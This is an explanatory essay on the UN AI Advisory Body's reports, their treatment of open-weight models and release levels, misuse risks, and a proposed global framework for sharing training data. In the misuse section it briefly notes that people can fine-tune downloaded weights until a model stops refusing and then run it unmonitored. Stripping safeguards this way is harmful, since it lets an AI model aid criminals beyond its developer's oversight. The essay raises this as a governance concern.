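# What the UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI said about open models and data

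## The Advisory Body and its two reports

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 39 experts, to recommend how governments might jointly govern artificial intelligence (AI). The group published an interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), and nine months later a final report with the same title (2024). Both reports are mostly about international institutions, but throughout they also address who gets to use and alter AI models and who controls the data used to train them.

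### Mandate and authority

Guterres announced the Advisory Body on 26 October 2023, and its members held their first meeting online the next day. In his launch remarks, *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, he promised that they would work independently and serve in a personal capacity. The terms of reference, which both reports reprint, provide for 38 members and a member secretary. The secretary was presumably Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, whose office housed the small donor-funded staff. Guterres chose the members from state nominations and responses to a public call. The United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* cites over 2,000 nominations and members from 33 countries.

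The terms of reference required the members to analyse the options for governing AI internationally by 31 December 2023, and they published that analysis on 21 December. Their second report, which could include detailed recommendations for a new international AI agency, was due by 31 August 2024 and came out on 19 September. The terms also required them to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives", which left little room for proposals that would take powers away from anyone.

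The members could only advise. Their reports do not bind any state or company, and in paragraph 206 of the final report they acknowledge that any decision to begin a formal process towards stronger global rules would lie with the UN's Member States. The reports use the word "we", but a note at the front of the final report, which also appears in the annexes of the interim report, describes the text as a "majority consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The members' employers did not endorse either report. Neither report has an annex of dissents, so an outsider cannot tell which points a minority opposed or how large the minority was, which matters most on contested subjects such as open models.

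### Models, weights and the AI divide

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Developers start with arbitrary values and run the model over a huge collection of text, images or other examples, called training data. After each batch, they adjust the weights slightly to bring the model's output closer to the data. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The term "compute" refers to this computing power and to the smaller amount that each later use requires.

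Anyone with a model's weights and suitable hardware can run the model without asking its developer. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset to suit a particular use, such as answering farmers' questions in a local language. Fine-tuning costs far less than training from scratch, so it may be the only realistic way for a country with little compute to get its own model.

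An open model is one whose weights the public can download. The usual alternative is for the developer to keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another. The developer can then refuse a request, cut off a user or withdraw the model, but it cannot do any of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. Figure 11 of the final report lists OpenAI's GPT-3 under API access, Meta's OPT under downloadable and BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, under fully open. The last two categories differ because a developer can release the weights but withhold other things, above all the training data.

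The reports use the word "enablers" for what a country needs to build or use AI. Paragraph 17 of the interim report lists data, compute and talent, and observes that only well-resourced states and large technology companies have all three. The AI divide is the gap between countries that have these enablers and countries that lack them. Paragraph 18 places this divide within older gaps, noting that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that more than 2.6 billion people still had no internet access in 2023.

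On compute, the members offer a stark figure in paragraph xl of the final report's executive summary. Of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models, not one is in a developing country. Their own footnote weakens it. Most such clusters lack the graphics processors that advanced AI depends on, so the count is only a proxy. Newer figures point the same way, however. According to The Next Web (2026), the UN's new scientific panel on AI reported in July 2026 that the United States controls around three quarters of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers and China roughly 15 per cent. (The 2024 count presumably leaves China out of the developing countries.)

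### Members with a stake in the debate

Several members worked for organisations that stood to gain or lose from how governments treat open models. The United Nations' official list, *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), gives their posts as of 26 October 2023. James Manyika, one of the two co-chairs, was a senior vice president at Google-Alphabet. Mira Murati was chief technology officer of OpenAI, and Natasha Crampton was chief responsible AI officer at Microsoft. All three companies sell access to models that run on their own servers.

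Nazneen Rajani, by contrast, was a lead researcher at Hugging Face, a company whose website is a main distribution point for downloadable models. Abeba Birhane advised the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, and Mozilla campaigned on open models. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* grants that malicious actors can abuse open models, but argues that the same is true of proprietary ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. In March 2024, midway through the Advisory Body's work, Mozilla (2024) publicised a joint letter urging the White House and Congress to use great caution in regulating the publication of open models. Jaan Tallinn had co-founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to human survival, including AI. Nobody on the list came from Meta, then the best-known large company to release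 its models' weights.

These affiliations show members' interests, but they are weak evidence of what a member thought or argued in meetings. Some members also changed jobs. By the day of the final report, Rajani was chief executive of another company, Collinear AI, and used that job title when presenting the findings to Fortune readers in *AI development is being hijacked by Big Tech and rich nations* (Rajani, 2024). Company employees were a small minority of the 39 members, most of whom came from universities, governments and non-profit groups.

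### The interim report: principles and functions

The members had less than two months for the interim report, and they used the time to settle what global governance of AI should achieve before asking who should do it. They called this "form follows function" and stated in paragraphs 45 and 79 that they were not proposing any single model. But in paragraph 53 they wrote that a "new organizational structure" should take on coordination and supervision, without describing one.

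In place of an institution they offered five guiding principles:

1. Governance of AI should include everyone and benefit everyone.
2. It should serve the public interest.
3. It should develop in step with the governance of data and promote data commons, meaning pools of data that many parties share under common rules.
4. It should be universal and networked, with companies, researchers and civil society taking part alongside states.
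5. It should rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and other commitments that states have already made, such as the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 development aims for 2030.

The report then lists seven functions in order of what the members call institutional "hardness". The softest is regular scientific assessment of where AI is heading. The next three are making different countries' rules work together, harmonising standards, and helping developers test and deploy systems across borders. The fifth is international collaboration on talent, compute and data sets. The sixth is risk monitoring with emergency response, and the hardest is compliance with agreed norms, some of them possibly binding. A table gives rough timetables of 6 to 12 months to set up scientific assessment, 12 to 24 months for wider access to AI's benefits, and more than 36 months for enforcement.

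The scheme includes models and data from the start, in the third principle and the fifth function. The place of open models is a little uncertain, because the heading of the fifth function includes "responsible sharing of open-source models", but the table of contents and the chart of the seven functions both omit those words. They may have been a late addition.

David Kaye, a law professor and former UN expert on freedom of expression, reviewed the interim report two months later in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (Kaye 2024). He welcomed its attention to concentrated power but found its principles too abstract to govern with, and noted that the members did not indicate which functions they thought advisable now. He also pointed out that they had diagnosed concentration without considering competition law and had never mentioned the UN's own human rights office. His criticism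 is fair, though some of these faults are to be expected in an interim report written in under two months.

### The consultation

The members invited comments until 31 March 2024 and received more than 250 written submissions from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals. They also held "deep dives", online sessions on specific subjects, with more than 500 expert participants in all. The final report gives the number of sessions as 18 in paragraph 2 but lists 19 in Annex D. The session on open source, which the members had promised in the interim report, took place on 1 May and also covered the general direction of the technology. They held sessions on intellectual property on 2 April and data on 13 May, and three on peace and security.

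Two surveys accompanied the Advisory Body's work. In May, 348 experts from 68 countries rated their concern about 14 kinds of harm from AI over the following 18 months. Paragraph 22 reports that 72 per cent were concerned or very concerned about malicious use by non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists, and 74 per cent about inequalities arising from concentrated control of the technology. The first concern is an argument against open models, since criminals can download them, and the second is an argument for them, since people outside the big companies can too. The organisers invited people from their own networks and through referrals, so the percentages reflect the views of a well-informed group, not the profession as a whole. An August survey of about 120 experts asked only about AI's benefits.

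The responses influenced the members' final report. According to paragraph 49, respondents broadly accepted the seven functions but wanted more on data, to put the third principle into practice. They disagreed about enforcement. Some asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth" (box 7), but according to paragraph 50's summary of the feedback, such powers would first need a treaty, and nobody had yet made the case for them. The final report also covers what Kaye had found missing. It mentions the human rights office throughout but gives competition law, which he saw as a central remedy, a modest place as a possible workshop topic in paragraph 108.

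### The final report: seven recommendations

The final report differs from its predecessor in kind. Each of its recommendations names a thing that the UN could set up.

| Recommendation | What it would involve | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| 1. International scientific panel on AI | Independent experts would report yearly on AI's capabilities and risks | Common understanding |
| 2. Policy dialogue on AI governance | Governments and others would meet twice a year at the UN | Common ground |
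| 3. AI standards exchange | Standards bodies, companies and civil society would keep a register of definitions and standards | Common ground |
| 4. Capacity development network | UN-affiliated centres would offer training, compute and data | **Common benefits** |
| 5. Global fund for AI | Public and private contributors would help countries that lack enablers | **Common benefits** |
| 6. Global AI data framework | States would agree on definitions, standards and exchange arrangements for training data | **Common benefits** |
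| 7. AI office in the UN Secretariat | A small staff would support the other proposals and advise the Secretary-General | Coherent effort |

Only the three recommendations on common benefits deal directly with models and data. They would provide the means to build and adapt AI, while the others would mostly provide information, meetings and coordination. But the main discussion of open models is in box 9, next to the proposal for a scientific panel, because the members thought the panel could help with the dispute over open and closed systems.

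The table does not include the agency that the terms of reference had raised as a possibility. The members write that they considered one but do not recommend it at present, though they would reconsider if the risks became more serious and more concentrated (paragraphs 8 and 194). They preferred a network with a small central staff, partly because they admit that large international institutions are hard to build (paragraph 191).

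### How a recommendation becomes UN action

No UN procedure turns an expert group's advice into policy. The Secretary-General can organise his own staff within the budget and mandates that states give him, but most other things require states to agree. UN member states agreed on digital cooperation in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted by consensus on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future, a meeting of heads of state and government. The Compact is a political commitment, not a treaty. Guterres had said at the launch that the Advisory Body's work would feed into the negotiations. The final report appeared only three days before states adopted the Compact, so most of the Body's influence on it must have come earlier, through the interim report and briefings such as those that annex C records for January, March and April.

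Carrying out a commitment in the Compact often requires a resolution of the General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a vote. Such resolutions are mostly recommendations to governments, but within the UN the Assembly can create bodies, define their tasks and approve money from the regular budget. In a later set of slides, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity*, UN staff listed what remained to be done after the Compact, including terms of reference for the scientific panel. A General Assembly resolution then authorised the panel, as *How AI could widen the global economic divide* notes, and by July 2026 its members had issued a preliminary report. The Assembly can create such a panel under its own powers, but a global fund also needs donors, and common standards for training data need governments and companies willing to apply them.

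## Open models: the case for access and the question of misuse

The Advisory Body wanted more countries to be able to adapt AI models to their own needs, and open models are the most direct way to allow this. Its support for open models became firmer between the interim and final reports, but its account of how criminals or hostile groups might misuse them did not develop as much. It never settled whether developers should withhold the weights of the most advanced systems.

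### From a suggestion to a shared resource

The Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Interim Report* (2023) mentions an unattributed suggestion that open models might reduce the control that rich states and large companies have over AI (paragraph 17). It adds that the impact and safety of open models are still under debate. Two paragraphs later it is more favorable, stating that open source, along with shared data and models, could do much to bring AI's benefits to more people. In paragraph 67 it calls for "responsible sharing of open-source models" but does not define "responsible", which could mean testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or merely documenting it properly.

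By September 2024 the UN AI Advisory Body had mostly dropped its hesitation. In paragraph xlii of the final report, the members write that all states need shared resources, "including open models", to take part in AI effectively. This is the clearest endorsement of open models in either report, but it comes in the executive summary. The closest passage in the body is paragraph 149, where the members propose to promote the sharing of AI models but do not say the models should be open.

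In paragraph 10, the Advisory Body describes one future in which fewer and fewer corporations develop larger and more powerful models, and another, which it hoped openness would lead to, in which many small and medium-sized models work together and serve many purposes. It wants its recommendations to make the second future more likely, "while also acknowledging the risks". It adds that the consultation session of 1 May 2024 on open source supported its view that the outcome is still undecided. Annex D gives only the session's title and date, so it is hard to tell how far the participants agreed with each other.

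The two futures differ in both the size of models and the number of organisations that control them, but a model's size does not determine how many organisations control it. A company can keep a small model closed or release a very large one, as Meta did in July 2024, two months before the final report, when it published the weights of a model with 405 billion parameters. Small open models would give the members less worry about misuse, but their preference for a world of smaller models does not settle what should happen when a developer wants to release a large one.

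### The argument in box 9

The members discuss open models mainly in box 9 of the final report. They call "open-source AI" something of a misnomer. Open-source software is code that anyone may inspect, change and pass on, but an AI developer can release some parts of a system and withhold others. The members therefore treat openness as a spectrum.

The advisory body takes its spectrum from a 2023 paper by Irene Solaiman, then policy director at Hugging Face, and reproduces it as Figure 11. The table below lists her six levels with some of her examples and adds two explanatory columns.

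| Level of release | What outsiders get | Examples | Can the developer end access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | PaLM (Google), Gopher (DeepMind) | There is none to end |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens in steps | GPT-2 (OpenAI), Stable Diffusion (Stability AI) | Only until the weights are public |
| Hosted | Use through a website or app | DALL-E 2 (OpenAI), Midjourney | Yes |
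| Cloud or API | Use from within other programs | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Yes |
| Downloadable | The weights | OPT (Meta), Craiyon | No |
| Fully open | The weights, code and training data | BLOOM (BigScience), GPT-J (EleutherAI) | No |

Solaiman also marks a trade-off along the scale. At the closed end, developers have high control over risk, but outsiders can audit little and few perspectives inform the work. At the open end, a whole community can do research and audit easily, but there is little control over risk. The members titled the figure "Corporate interests and openness", which is odd because the trade-off would exist even if no company had an interest in the matter. The figure's examples all date from 2022 or earlier.

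In the box, the members describe several benefits of openness. Developers around the world can experiment with a system and build new applications. Public funders often require openness, and some industry leaders consider it vital to economic growth. Users can check for bias and repeat others' results. The members also write that users can examine a system's inner workings and understand how it makes decisions, but this claim is too strong. The weights are billions of numbers, and in paragraph 42 of the same report the members state that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough to control its outputs fully. Open weights do let outside researchers run experiments that a closed model would not allow, but that is a smaller benefit.

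One sentence in the box is hard to reconcile with the figure. The members write that "in most cases" open-source models are available as application programming interfaces, and that the developer does not then share the original code. On Solaiman's scale this is API access, a level at which outsiders cannot download anything. If the sentence were true, most open-source models would lack the benefits the members had just described, because nobody can inspect or rebuild a model through an interface that hides its code and weights. Perhaps the members meant that most people who use open models do so through a hosting company, which is plausible but a different claim.

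They offer fewer arguments for closed systems, which they say give developers greater control and can be more efficient because the code does not keep changing through public contributions. They note that companies often cite "AI safety", a phrase they put in quotation marks, when refusing to disclose how a system works. They do not discuss when the companies might be right.

### Meaningful openness

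The members themselves favour "meaningful openness", an idea they credit to a 2024 paper by Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse on open-washing, the practice of advertising a model as open while withholding much of it. They place meaningful openness between two extremes and say that developers could tailor it to different uses. Its central feature is that outsiders can scrutinise and independently audit data that a developer discloses from training and fine-tuning.

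It is not clear which extremes they mean. Earlier in the box they describe the debate as one between full openness, where a developer shares every component and data set, and partial openness, where it shares only the weights. A position between these two would require more disclosure than most developers of downloadable models offer, and it would assume that the weights are released. But the figure runs from fully open to fully closed, and a position between those two could allow a company to keep its weights private while auditors examined its data. A government would need to know which reading is right before acting on the idea, because the two differ on whether the public could download a powerful model.

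The members are more definite about data. They consider disclosure essential, "even if limited to key elements", for understanding a model's performance, reproducing it and assessing legal risks. Limited disclosure would work reasonably well for assessing legal risks, for example by showing whether a company had used copyrighted books. It would not usually be enough to reproduce the model, which would require the data itself or something very close to it. The members cover rules for recording where data came from in their separate proposal for a data framework.

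They also observe that the definition of open-source AI was still changing, and cite draft 0.0.3 of one by the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. That draft was mostly a list of freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system. In *NTIA engages civil society on questions of open foundation models for AI*, the Initiative's staff wrote that they were on course to deliver a usable definition by the end of October 2024, the month after the final report. The Initiative met that date with version 1.0, which keeps the four freedoms and also requires developers to provide the weights, the code, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require them to publish the data.

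The final definition is fairly close to what the members wanted on data, but a system either meets it or does not, whereas the members asked for grades of openness. The definition also covers the terms of use, which the members do not discuss in box 9. The Open Source Initiative objected to licences such as the one for Meta's Llama 2 because their terms favour the original distributor. A start-up in a developing country that fine-tunes such a model depends on those terms, even if it knows a lot about the training data. However, a licence that allows use for any purpose cannot ban harmful uses.

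### A request without a mandate

The members left the grades of openness undefined and recommended in box 9 that their proposed scientific panel coordinate a process to define them. They hoped this would help governments and users choose between models based on evidence, and would make open-washing harder.

The members leave the request out of the panel's mandate in Recommendation 1, which consists of an annual report on AI's capabilities and risks, quarterly digests on uses of AI for the SDGs, and occasional reports on emerging issues. In paragraph 93 they mention the open-versus-closed debate only as an example of an issue to which the panel "could contribute". They also leave the work out of the first-year deliverables of the proposed AI office in box 15. A state that adopted the numbered recommendations word for word would have no obligation to start the process.

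The panel may also have been the wrong choice for sorting models by what their developers release. That work is more like keeping a register of definitions than reviewing research, and the members proposed another body, the AI standards exchange, to keep such a register. Scientists could still supply the evidence on what each grade of release makes possible.

### Misuse

The members write in box 9 that open-source systems present "both risks and opportunities". They then describe the opportunities in detail but name no specific harm that could result from publishing weights.

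A developer normally trains its model to refuse requests such as help with making a weapon, and can watch for suspicious use on its own servers. Someone who downloads the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing, then run it unmonitored. If researchers later discover a dangerous ability, the developer can publish a safer version but cannot delete the copies people already have. The members do not discuss this permanence, although it is probably the most important difference between the two halves of Solaiman's scale.

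The advisory body was aware of the risk of misuse. In paragraph 70 of the interim report, it warns that AI models could make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, that AI tools increase the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure, and that such tools can spread across the world "at the stroke of a key". In box 3 of the final report, it urges states to adopt controls that keep powerful AI systems from criminal and terrorist groups, including procedures for retiring military systems at the end of their life. But it does not connect either passage to open release, even though a public download is one of the simplest ways for such a group to get a capable model.

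The same gap affects some of the Advisory Body's ideas for institutions. The interim report's table of global governance functions includes an emergency capacity with "off-switches". An off-switch can work for a model in a data centre, but it is difficult to see who would operate one for a model on thousands of private computers. The report's chart of existing or emerging governance arrangements also includes licensing before release, which would let a regulator stop a dangerous model from becoming public. None of the seven final recommendations takes up licensing.

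None of this shows that open models do more harm than good, or refutes Mozilla's argument that public scrutiny makes AI safer. A fair assessment would measure how much a release adds to what an attacker could already do with closed models, search engines and ordinary software. A small model that answers farmers' questions presumably adds almost nothing, while a system that can plan an intrusion into a power grid could add a lot. The members' spectrum does not capture this difference, because it measures how much a developer releases and not what the released model can do.

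### What the expert poll can show

The May 2024 poll gives some idea of how experts compared the dangers on each side. Nearly equal shares were concerned or very concerned about malicious use by non-state actors and about inequalities from concentrated control over AI. The gap was wider for the highest rating, which 42 per cent chose for malicious use and 48 per cent chose for inequality.

Annex E breaks down the ratings further, on a scale from 1 to 5. Respondents from Western Europe and allied countries, the group that includes the United States, gave malicious use an average of 4.00, and respondents from elsewhere gave it 4.05. They rated inequality at 4.06 and 4.14 respectively. So there is little sign that respondents from rich countries feared misuse while those from poorer ones feared exclusion. Men and women differed more. Women rated inequality at 4.28 and malicious use at 4.06,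 while men rated malicious use slightly higher than inequality, at 4.01 against 3.95.

These differences are too small to tell us much, especially in a sample that the organisers drew from their own networks and referrals. About half of the respondents came from the Western group. The annex does not say how many people were invited, so readers cannot calculate a response rate. More importantly, the organisers did not ask about open models. An expert worried about both harms could favour open release, oppose it, or think it makes little difference.

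### Leaving the limit undecided

The members raise a possible restriction on open release only in paragraph 108(f), where they suggest that companies and civil society might attend policy workshops on several subjects, including the "limits (if any) of open-source approaches to the most advanced forms of AI". They do not say who should decide after the workshops, or by when.

There is a good case for this caution. In 2024 experts disagreed about how much open models added to existing dangers, and any fixed threshold for an "advanced" model would soon have been out of date. A mistaken limit would also have done the most harm to the countries that the members most wanted to help, because those countries could not train a replacement for a model that others had decided not to release. In paragraph 38 of the interim report, the members had warned about "missed uses", or benefits lost through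 too much caution. By their count, 118 countries were not party to any of seven major AI agreements and initiatives outside the UN, and it was reasonable to want those countries involved in the discussion before anyone set a limit.

The case against starts from the fact that developers kept releasing models while the UN deliberated. A government that decides too late to restrict a hosted model can still have the service shut down, but it cannot recover the weights of a downloadable one. The members accepted the general principle, writing in paragraph 31 of the interim report that scientific uncertainty should not lead to "governance paralysis" and in paragraph 206 of the final report that waiting for a threat to emerge may mean responding too late.

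On balance, the Advisory Body was right not to set a threshold, but it could have recommended a procedure. Paragraph 197 describes one it could have adapted. In 1975, biologists agreed to limits on gene-splicing research that matched the level of containment to the estimated risk of each experiment and in effect ruled out the most dangerous ones. The members cite this as a precedent for a future AI agency but do not apply it to open release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar tiered approach for AI models, in which developers could share more capable systems once they had demonstrated their safety, and would withhold or restrict them where there was a credible threat of misuse. Someone would still have to judge the evidence, and developers might disagree about what counts as demonstrating safety, but nobody would need to know in advance what level of capability is too dangerous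 to release.

Later evidence has made the question more pressing. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviewed research on general-purpose AI with contributions from over 100 experts. The UN and 29 countries each nominated a representative to its advisory panel. According to a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the report found that technical safeguards were improving but still had significant limitations, and that misuse was harder to prevent and trace for open-weight models. The difficulty of tracing matters for the Advisory Body's own scheme. In paragraph 207, the members suggest that states might consider a stronger international institution if developers deployed systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state. A modified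 copy of an open model could come close to this description.

### Digital public goods and the Global Digital Compact

UN agencies already had a term, "digital public good", for openly available technology that serves development. It refers to open software, data, content or AI models that meet a published standard covering open licensing, privacy and the avoidance of harm. The members do not recommend in either report that governments treat open models or data sets as digital public goods. The term appears in Figure 9 of the final report, a chart of UN documents on AI that lists a digital public goods standard for AI systems from the UN Development Programme and the Digital Public Goods Alliance.

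This is surprising, because the standard would have given them an existing way to combine openness with some protection against harm, and perhaps a definition of "responsible sharing". It would not have made releases reversible, since removing a model from an official list after a review does not delete the copies on people's computers.

In the Global Digital Compact, member states endorsed open AI models more directly than their expert advisers had in the body of the final report. They counted open models among digital public goods, along with open-source software and open data, and committed to developing and maintaining open models that are safe and secure and that benefit society as a whole. They did not set a limit for the most advanced systems either, and "safe and secure" is as open to interpretation as "responsible" was.

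### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In 2025, the General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and others, through resolution 79/325. The Dialogue's subjects include the development of open-source software, open data and open AI models, which the Assembly framed as a matter of development rather than limits.

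The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has a narrower role. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as strictly scientific and non-political, and its task as documenting where scientists agree and disagree. This mandate covers only part of the request in box 9. The panel can assess whether released weights have helped attackers, or whether data disclosure makes audits more reliable. It can also inform governments about how much openness to permit for a given level of danger, but that decision is political and belongs to them.

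The UN scientific panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, the week before the first Global Dialogue was due to take place in Geneva. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subject areas, including security and the management of AI. In the press release for the report, co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". His warning applies to both open and closed models, but malicious users have more freedom with open ones. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027, three years after the Advisory Body asked for an evidence-based approach to openness.

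## The proposed global framework for AI training data

A country that downloads an open model still needs data to adapt it. The Advisory Body wanted developers to disclose their training data, which could help outsiders judge a model but would not give a health ministry or a start-up more data of its own to train on. To address this, the Advisory Body proposed a global AI data framework as its sixth recommendation. The framework would mainly provide common definitions, standards and template contracts under which people and organisations that hold data could let others train AI on it.

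### Misuse, missed uses and missing data

In paragraph 139 of its final report, the UN AI Advisory Body distinguishes three problems with data. Developers may misuse it, for instance by infringing privacy. Institutions may miss good uses for data they already hold. Some data is also missing because large parts of the world produce few usable records. The members give health care as an example, writing that around half of the leading datasets come from a dozen organisations, ten in North America, one in Europe and one in Asia. Their footnote cites the *Internet Health Report*, a Mozilla publication about the health of the internet, so they may have mistaken a figure about AI datasets in general for one about medicine.

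The members also mention farming, where a useful model needs combined records of climate, soil and crop management. Poor regions often lack the means to collect them. People can also be missing from the data, and someone with no birth record or bank history may be unable to get credit or government benefits. The members doubt that synthetic data, which a computer generates to imitate real records, can fill more than part of the gap.

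Another obstacle is that only one developer may use some existing data. In paragraph 169, the members call the market for training data a "wild west" in which some developers take the approach of "grab what you can and hide it in opaque algorithms" and others sign exclusive contracts for proprietary data. They connect these contracts with a warning from the United Kingdom's competition regulator that competition in the market for the most advanced models could suffer.

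The members' August 2024 survey gives some support to their concern about data, but less to the global framework they proposed. About 70 experts rated 13 barriers to poorer countries benefiting from AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, difficulty in collecting new data averaged 4.28 and lack of access to existing datasets 4.17. A lack of international governance, interoperability and standards had the lowest average, 3.71.

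### From a principle to a recommendation

The proposal began as the interim report's third guiding principle, on data governance and data commons. In a single paragraph, the Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence said that legal and technical arrangements should protect personal data while "actively facilitating" its use, and that governments should encourage public data commons on problems such as climate change, public health and crisis response. The members did not say who would run a commons or what its rules would be, although they asked during the consultation how countries could share datasets without giving up privacy.

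Respondents found this too thin and, according to paragraph 142 of the final report, wanted a fuller account of how developers' practices in sourcing, using and concealing training data threaten rights and concentrate economic power. They wanted different remedies. Box 7 records that governments asked for international guidelines that put privacy, data protection and fair use first. International and civil society organisations asked for non-exclusive access to training data, so that more developers could compete. Academics wanted the UN to deal with the subject soon. Recommendation 6 is an attempt to provide both more control over data and more access to it, which are hard to provide at once.

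### What the framework would contain

The recommendation has three parts. The first is a set of definitions and principles for governing training data, drawn partly from existing good practice and meant to promote cultural and linguistic diversity. The members list some principles in paragraph 171, including privacy, stewardship and interoperability, but consider the full details beyond their scope.

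The second part is common standards for the provenance and use of training data. Provenance means a record of where data came from, on what terms it was collected, and how others have changed it since. If this record accompanied a dataset, a regulator in one country could check the origins of a model trained in another. A brief by the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data adds that investigators could tell whether a fault in a model came from bad data or bad design. The members do not specify what the record should contain or who would inspect it.

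The third part is a group of mechanisms for exchanging data:

- **Data trusts**, in which trustees control access to pooled data on terms that the suppliers set.
- **Global marketplaces**, where developers could obtain anonymised data, meaning data stripped of details that identify people.
- **Model agreements**, or standard contracts that parties in different countries could adopt instead of drafting their own.

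Data commons are not on this list, but governments could promote them alongside the framework (paragraph 177). The proposed capacity network and global fund could help to store and analyse the shared data.

### A voluntary legal form

The advisory body suggests that an organisation such as the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) start developing the framework. UNCITRAL drafts treaties, model laws and other texts that countries can use to make their commercial laws more alike. Other organisations would contribute, including the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency that deals with copyright and patents.

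The process would not have to end in a treaty. Paragraph 170 describes a short framework of principles and definitions, to which negotiators could add protocols one at a time. A protocol might contain a model contract or a "techno-legal" arrangement, which presumably means legal terms that software helps to enforce. For example, countries could agree on a contract for sharing crop data without first settling their differences over medical records.

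Under paragraph 175, the framework would not create new rights over data, prescribe how existing rights apply internationally or override national data protection law. These limits make agreement more likely, but they leave out the most contested question about training data, which is whether a developer needs permission to train on copyrighted work. They are also in tension with some of the members' own aims. Paragraph 171 includes "rights enhancement" among its principles, and the executive summary mentions fair compensation for data subjects, the people whom data describes. Without a new right to payment, compensation would depend on existing law or on what the suppliers could negotiate.

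### A data trust for health and climate records

*Governing AI for Humanity* explains data trusts in box 14. Box 12 gives an example of data worth pooling: records of disease from many countries, combined with weather records to study how climate change affects health. The example helps show how a trust might work, though the report does not connect the two.

Hospitals and health ministries would supply records of when and where people fell ill, and weather services would supply temperature and rainfall data. The suppliers would keep their legal rights and set the terms of use. For example, they might allow researchers to train models that forecast outbreaks but forbid insurers to use the data to set premiums. Trustees would apply these terms to each request, so that a developer could deal with one body instead of fifty ministries. The trustees would also need to check what the developer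 did and end its access if it broke the terms.

The developer could train its model on a computer that the trust controls and take only the finished weights, without receiving a copy of the records. A model trained on data from many climates should forecast better than one trained on a single country's records. In return for their data, the suppliers could ask to use the model for free.

The weakest point is privacy. Suppose the trust removes patients' names but keeps each patient's age, diagnosis, district and date of illness. If only one 81-year-old in a small district caught dengue fever that week, someone could learn the name from a neighbour or a local newspaper. The trust could reduce this risk by replacing the district with a region and the date with a month, but the researchers need precise places and dates to match illnesses with the weather. The Global Partnership for Sustainable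 Development Data states that AI models have re-identified people even after training on de-identified or aggregated data, though it cites no study.

Trustees also lose much of their power once training ends. They can refuse further access to the records, but it may be difficult or impossible to remove one patient's data from a trained model. If the developer then publishes the weights, which the members' support for open models would encourage, anyone can probe the model for traces of the records. A careful trust would have to decide before training whether the developer could release the model, and box 14 does not discuss this.

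Representation is another difficulty, because a health ministry can sign a contract without its patients' agreement or even their knowledge. The members acknowledge that controlling the use of one's own data takes more time, expertise and confidence than most people have. Trustees could exercise that control on patients' behalf, but only if patients had some say in choosing them or setting the terms. A trust also can't do much about missing data, since a country with few clinics has few records to contribute.

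### Controlled sharing and open data

All the exchange mechanisms in Recommendation 6 involve some control over who uses the data, unlike an open dataset that anyone can download. The table compares the main options.

| Arrangement | Who can train on the data | What the supplier keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open dataset | Anyone | Credit, and licence terms that are hard to enforce | The power to limit or withdraw use |
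| Marketplace for anonymised data | Anyone who meets the price and terms | Payment, and a contract with each buyer | Control over copies, and use by people who cannot pay |
| Data trust | Developers whom the trustees approve | Legal rights, and the power to end access | Public scrutiny, and speed |

A data commons can fall anywhere in this range, depending on its rules. Weather records could be open with little risk, but medical records generally could not, so a sensible framework would offer several options and guidance on choosing between them. The Advisory Body offers several options but little guidance on how to choose.

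The choice also affects the public scrutiny of training data that they want. Trustees could let an independent auditor examine the records behind a disease model, but the public would have to rely on the auditor's word. That is probably the best available compromise for medical data, though the case for secrecy would be much weaker for a collection of old newspapers.

### Objections to the framework

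The members blame exclusive contracts for concentrating the market, but nothing in Recommendation 6 would forbid or limit them, and paragraph 172 leaves competition policy to national and regional authorities. David Kaye had already criticised the interim report for neglecting competition law. Standard contracts might still draw some data holders away from exclusive deals by making it cheaper to license data to many developers. That could work for a small archive that cannot afford lawyers, but it would do little to sway a large publisher if one company has offered it a premium for exclusivity.

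From a human rights perspective, a framework built on contracts neglects people who are not parties to them. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data argues that individual consent cannot govern the value and harm created by combining many people's data, and it favours trusts and cooperatives that can bargain collectively. It largely agrees with the members on this point, but goes further by asking for ways for communities and states to challenge the use of their data and seek a remedy, including across borders. It also wants minimum standards for the workers who label training data. The members noted in the interim report that some AI development relies on cheap and exploitable labour in the Global South, but Recommendation 6 does not mention these workers.

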